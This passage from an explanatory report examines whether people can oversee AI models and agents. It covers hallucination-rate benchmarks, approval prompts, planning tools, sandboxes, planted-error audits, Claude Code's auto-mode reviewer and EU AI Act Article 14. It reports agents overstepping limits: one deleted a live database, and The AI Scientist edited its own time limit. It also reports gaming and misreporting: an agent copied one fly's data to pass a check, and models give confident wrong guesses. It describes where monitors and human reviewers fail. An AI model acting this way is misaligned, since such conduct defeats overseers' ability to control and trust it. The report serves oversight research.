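In a separate study, people judged whether models' answers were right. They rarely marked wrong answers as correct for easy additions and many of the anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. On the other questions, they made this mistake too often to be safe at almost every level of difficulty. They could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. Unlike the recruiter experiment, this study directly measured how poorly people detect errors, but it doesn't show how detection changes as errors get rarer.

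Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but chosen examples can't show how common a failure is. Those models are now old too, and later tests measure guessing more systematically.

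### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions on 42 topics measure both a model's knowledge and whether it can identify gaps in that knowledge. The paper reported that, when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

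Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. This figure and those below come from the firm's tests in autumn 2026. The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on an answer.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
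| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These are not shares of all answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals to answer. It is almost the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues used to track guessing. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is therefore

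(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, but its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of questions wrong. The hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of responses that are not correct. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, so a low rate is not a sign of great knowledge.

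A capable model doesn't have to guess this often. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point drop from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then the top-ranked model overall. The shift from refusals to wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues found is therefore not an inevitable result of making models more capable.

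Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test between September and November, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones, so the increase from 51% to 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's newer model guesses more. The rate also depends on the effort setting, since Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort. The test mainly covers knowledge stored in the model, so a chatbot that searches the web may guess less in everyday use.

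A model that guesses is harder to supervise because its guesses look like its other answers. When a model declines to answer, the user can see that it failed without checking anything. The table compares two invented models, one that can answer more questions correctly but often guesses at the rest, and one that can answer fewer but usually declines the rest.

| Per 100 questions | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, usually declines |
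|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 4 |
| No answer | 8 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |

A user of the first model has to check 92 answers to find all 12 errors, and the many right answers give them reason to accept the rest. They would have to catch eight of the errors to be left with four, the most that a user of the second model could miss. The second model's users may well miss a larger share of its errors, because errors are rarer among its answers (one in 16, compared with about one in eight). However, they have to find 36 answers some other way, compared with eight for the first model's users, and a user with nowhere else to look may prefer the model that guesses.

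## Whether human review can keep up with agents

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will occasionally make one that nobody can undo, so its work still needs checking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can check it well if developers and employers redesign the job. Others would leave most of the checking to machines. Monperrus wants companies to stop requiring people to review most code, and Anthropic has begun replacing most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check.

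According to *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), people supervising an agent must know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and step in before a small error spreads. Companies mostly provide ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are often easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But someone who can't follow the agent's work won't know when to pause it.

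### Fewer prompts, kept for actions that can't be undone

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "action gating", in which the agent stops to ask permission before a step with serious consequences. It may offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. If the agent asks only before such steps, people have fewer prompts to read, and each one is more likely to matter.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives a rough idea of how much it could help to show prompts less often. If this kept people as alert as the testers were early in a session, they would catch about three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did after a long run of prompts, but they would still approve five out of six. People might read more carefully if they saw only one prompt a day, but the experiment can't show this because the testers saw a steady stream.

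Someone also has to decide which actions an agent should ask about, and preferences differ. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to decide when to ask. It asks more often about parts of a program where the developer keeps refusing changes and less often about parts where the developer keeps approving them.

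The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on 11 code changes. They gave Hedwig invented approval histories for two developers, one cautious and one permissive, and gave Claude Code the developers' preferences as written rules. Another AI model judged which changes needed a check-in.

| Simulated developer | Tool | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
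| Cautious | Claude Code with written rules | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written rules | None needed | 0 |

Shukla and colleagues think a missed check-in is worse than an unneeded one, which takes the developer a couple of seconds. That is reasonable for a single prompt, but people who get many unneeded prompts can learn to approve them without reading. The comparison is only a demonstration, because they ran each version once and no real developers took part.

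Hedwig also treats approvals as a sign that similar actions are acceptable, so a developer who approves everything without reading will train it to request approval less often. It records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might limit the problem, but only a study with real users could show whether it does.

### Agreeing a plan first

A developer can correct a misunderstanding in a plan before the agent has written any code. Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues built, makes the agent state its assumptions, say what evidence it has for each, and list the alternatives it rejected.

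Sixteen developers each planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents then carried out all the plans without further help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Points developers raised | 54 | 83 |
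| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Developers' requests in the final plan that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to write the code | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of writing the code | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Waypoint added about 16 minutes and 86 cents per feature, but developers using it asked for more evidence, and agents carried out a larger share of their requests. The shares aren't strictly comparable because the requests differed between the two tools. Under the ordinary plans, agents ignored seven requests, six of which concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages.

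It is less clear whether planning produced better software. All 32 programs written with a plan passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but so did 16 programs that agents wrote without one. The tests were incomplete, and one program passed even though the agent had skipped the planned changes to the web and mobile versions. Planning may matter more on larger jobs, where an early misunderstanding affects more of the work.

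Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Their extra confidence may have been justified, since agents followed these plans more closely. It could also be a new source of overreliance if a well-organised plan raises people's confidence more than their understanding. Felder and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right because they didn't plant errors in the plans.

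How much a plan should specify is a separate problem. Passi and Singh observed it in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test whether agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks to a scientific standard. The team debated whether to give agents a minimal prompt, with little more than the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that also supplied intermediate steps and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. An ordinary user who writes a maximal prompt has already done much of the work they hoped to hand over. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run.

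Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents and then analysed discussions on Reddit. There, developers described putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervision, and turning advice they kept repeating into reusable instructions. Developers therefore spend some of the time that agents save on preparing the agents' work.

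### Reviewing work in batches

An agent can finish a self-contained piece of work and show all the changes together instead of asking about each step. Mitchell and colleagues favour this because people can judge related actions more easily side by side. The agent also interrupts people once instead of many times. But a review at the end can't prevent damage, so this approach suits work that people can undo.

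A batch can also be too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log was 7,230 words long, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Checking only the answer is much quicker, but it can miss a faulty method. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. Instead it in effect copied one fly's data to stand in for the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed how the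 agent had reached its answer.

Passi and Singh recommend a middle course in which the system shows a few signals that reveal important errors. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, used a graph of a fly's left and right front legs this way. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the two lines rise and fall together, a reviewer can see at a glance that something is wrong.

No single signal is enough to find every error. Ryo also described a mistake that can occur when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so every label can end up attached to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible. Someone has to know about this mistake to look for it. The fieldwork shows how such errors escape notice, but not how often they do.

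### Limits on what an agent may touch

A technical limit works even when the user is tired or the agent's explanation is persuasive. Replit adopted such a limit after its agent deleted a live database. If an agent can't reach the live database, nobody has to notice a dangerous request in time.

Limits on an agent have to be somewhere the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research system. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Hedwig avoids this kind of problem because the surrounding program, not the language model, enforces a developer's absolute rules.

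Limits on agents take work to maintain and make the agents less useful. Anthropic says that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent, needs new settings for each added capability, and that network access breaks the isolation. People also remove limits that get in their way. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any program to run.

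An agent can still make mistakes inside its limits. For example, an agent allowed to edit only a project's own files can fill them with faulty code. Limits mainly reduce the loss from an error, which makes it more reasonable to check less, but they don't help anyone find the errors that remain.

### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

An employer can plant known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the employer could give a reviewer who misses these errors a break, a different task or more training.

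The results can also give an estimate of how many real errors got through:

total real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a month's work, and a reviewer finds 14 of them (70%) along with 7 real errors. The work probably contained about 10 real errors, so about 3 got through. This assumes the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones. The estimate is also rough, because a reviewer who finds 14 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%.

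Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, as bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe and colleagues' visual searches. But someone has to create and track them, and remove any that reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot planted errors rather than real ones.

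They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This takes less work than planting errors, but the result is harder to interpret because reviewers may have become faster with experience.

To limit fatigue, they propose compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running work, and rotation between tasks with and without AI. Working without AI also helps people keep the skills they need for reviewing. These measures require extra staff. If each person alternates between half an hour of watching an agent and half an hour of other work, constant supervision takes two people, and each has to catch up on what happened while they were away.

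The evidence that breaks would help people review agents' work is indirect, coming from older research on vigilance and the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment. Even a rested reviewer might do no better than the testers did at the start of a session, when they missed most of the dangerous commands.

Reviewers also need a reason to object. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it, and that employers drop output targets that discourage careful review. This matters most for a team whose manager expects agents to replace staff, because careful review slows the work that is supposed to justify the job cuts.

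### Automated tests and AI reviewers

Automated tests aren't subject to fatigue and can run after every change. But they check only what someone thought to test, as the fruit-fly task shows. Some requirements are also hard to test. Of the 210 conditions for the finished work in the Waypoint plans, agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence, while the other 49 (23%) needed human judgment.

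An AI reviewer can examine things nobody has written a test for. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing the project's own code, go ahead without review. For riskier actions, a separate AI model compares the agent's next action with the user's request and a set of rules. This reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

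In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic also ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to human testers. Auto mode blocked 89%, far more than the testers refused. The published figures are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
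| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to auto mode would have stopped only 6 more commands, and 110 would still have got past both. This is strong evidence against relying on people who approve prompts by habit, but the experiment didn't test specialists who carefully review a few important actions.

Auto mode also did better in records of real use, but this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

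Auto mode makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's tests, an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

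Auto mode also checks only whether an action is dangerous. Writing a wrong formula into a harmless file is safe by this standard, so catching the error takes tests or another kind of review. Other AI models can do that review, as they did when Claude rewrote Bun, but they may miss the same errors as the first model. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a 2023 chemistry project in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from its flawed ones. Current models are much better, but a reviewer's opinion is still weaker evidence than a check that always answers its specific question correctly.

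### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematics has a check of this kind in proof assistants, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds.

If an AI system produced 700 mathematics manuscripts and 300 of them came with computer-checkable proofs, the other 400 would need another kind of review. If a specialist took 20 hours to check each one, the review would take 8,000 hours, or more than four people working full-time for a year. The specialists could still miss an error as small as a wrong sign, which a proof assistant would catch if the formal version included the step where it occurs.

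For the 300 manuscripts with computer-checked proofs, people no longer need to check each step, but they still need to check what the computer has proved. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but their formal definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof assistant will correctly accept the proof, but the proof doesn't establish anything about real primes.

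A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement and check that they match the manuscript's claim. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. If each manuscript took an hour, one person would need seven or eight working weeks to get through all 300. A formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth having.

Proof assistants can also check software, if someone can state exactly what the software should do. This is simple for a program that sorts a list, but not for a feature that should be "easy to use". Experimental science has the same problem. A computer can confirm that an agent calculated an average correctly, but a biologist has to know that the calculation should treat each fly separately.

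Outside mathematics, reviewers may not even have the records they need. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run.

### What Article 14 requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that works on an ordinary website would probably fall outside this category. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

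- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The safeguards must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

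These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. According to VdA, another law firm, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products or serving as their safety components.

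### Green's criticism and a reply

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, though the evidence suggests they can't. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and lets its maker and the agency using it blame someone else. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using it and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works.

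Later research supports much of this criticism. For example, trained doctors still followed flawed advice from ChatGPT, which suggests that being aware of automation bias isn't enough to prevent it. Passi and Singh share Green's concern about blame, and warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take responsibility for failures they had little power to prevent.

The Act's text offers a partial reply. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, so a system that nobody can oversee should fail the requirement. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an independent guide, points out that Article 26(2) also makes deployers responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support. On this reading, the law requires the conditions that Passi and Singh say effective oversight needs.

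But the reply works only if authorities can tell effective oversight from a person clicking "approve". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess a requirement for human oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A provider could warn overseers about the bias and still give them an interface that encourages it.

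A more direct test would be to plant errors in the system's output. A provider could have typical overseers work with the system under realistic time pressure, and report how many serious errors they caught and how many correct outputs they wrongly rejected. This would be a practical way to provide the evidence Green demands. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.
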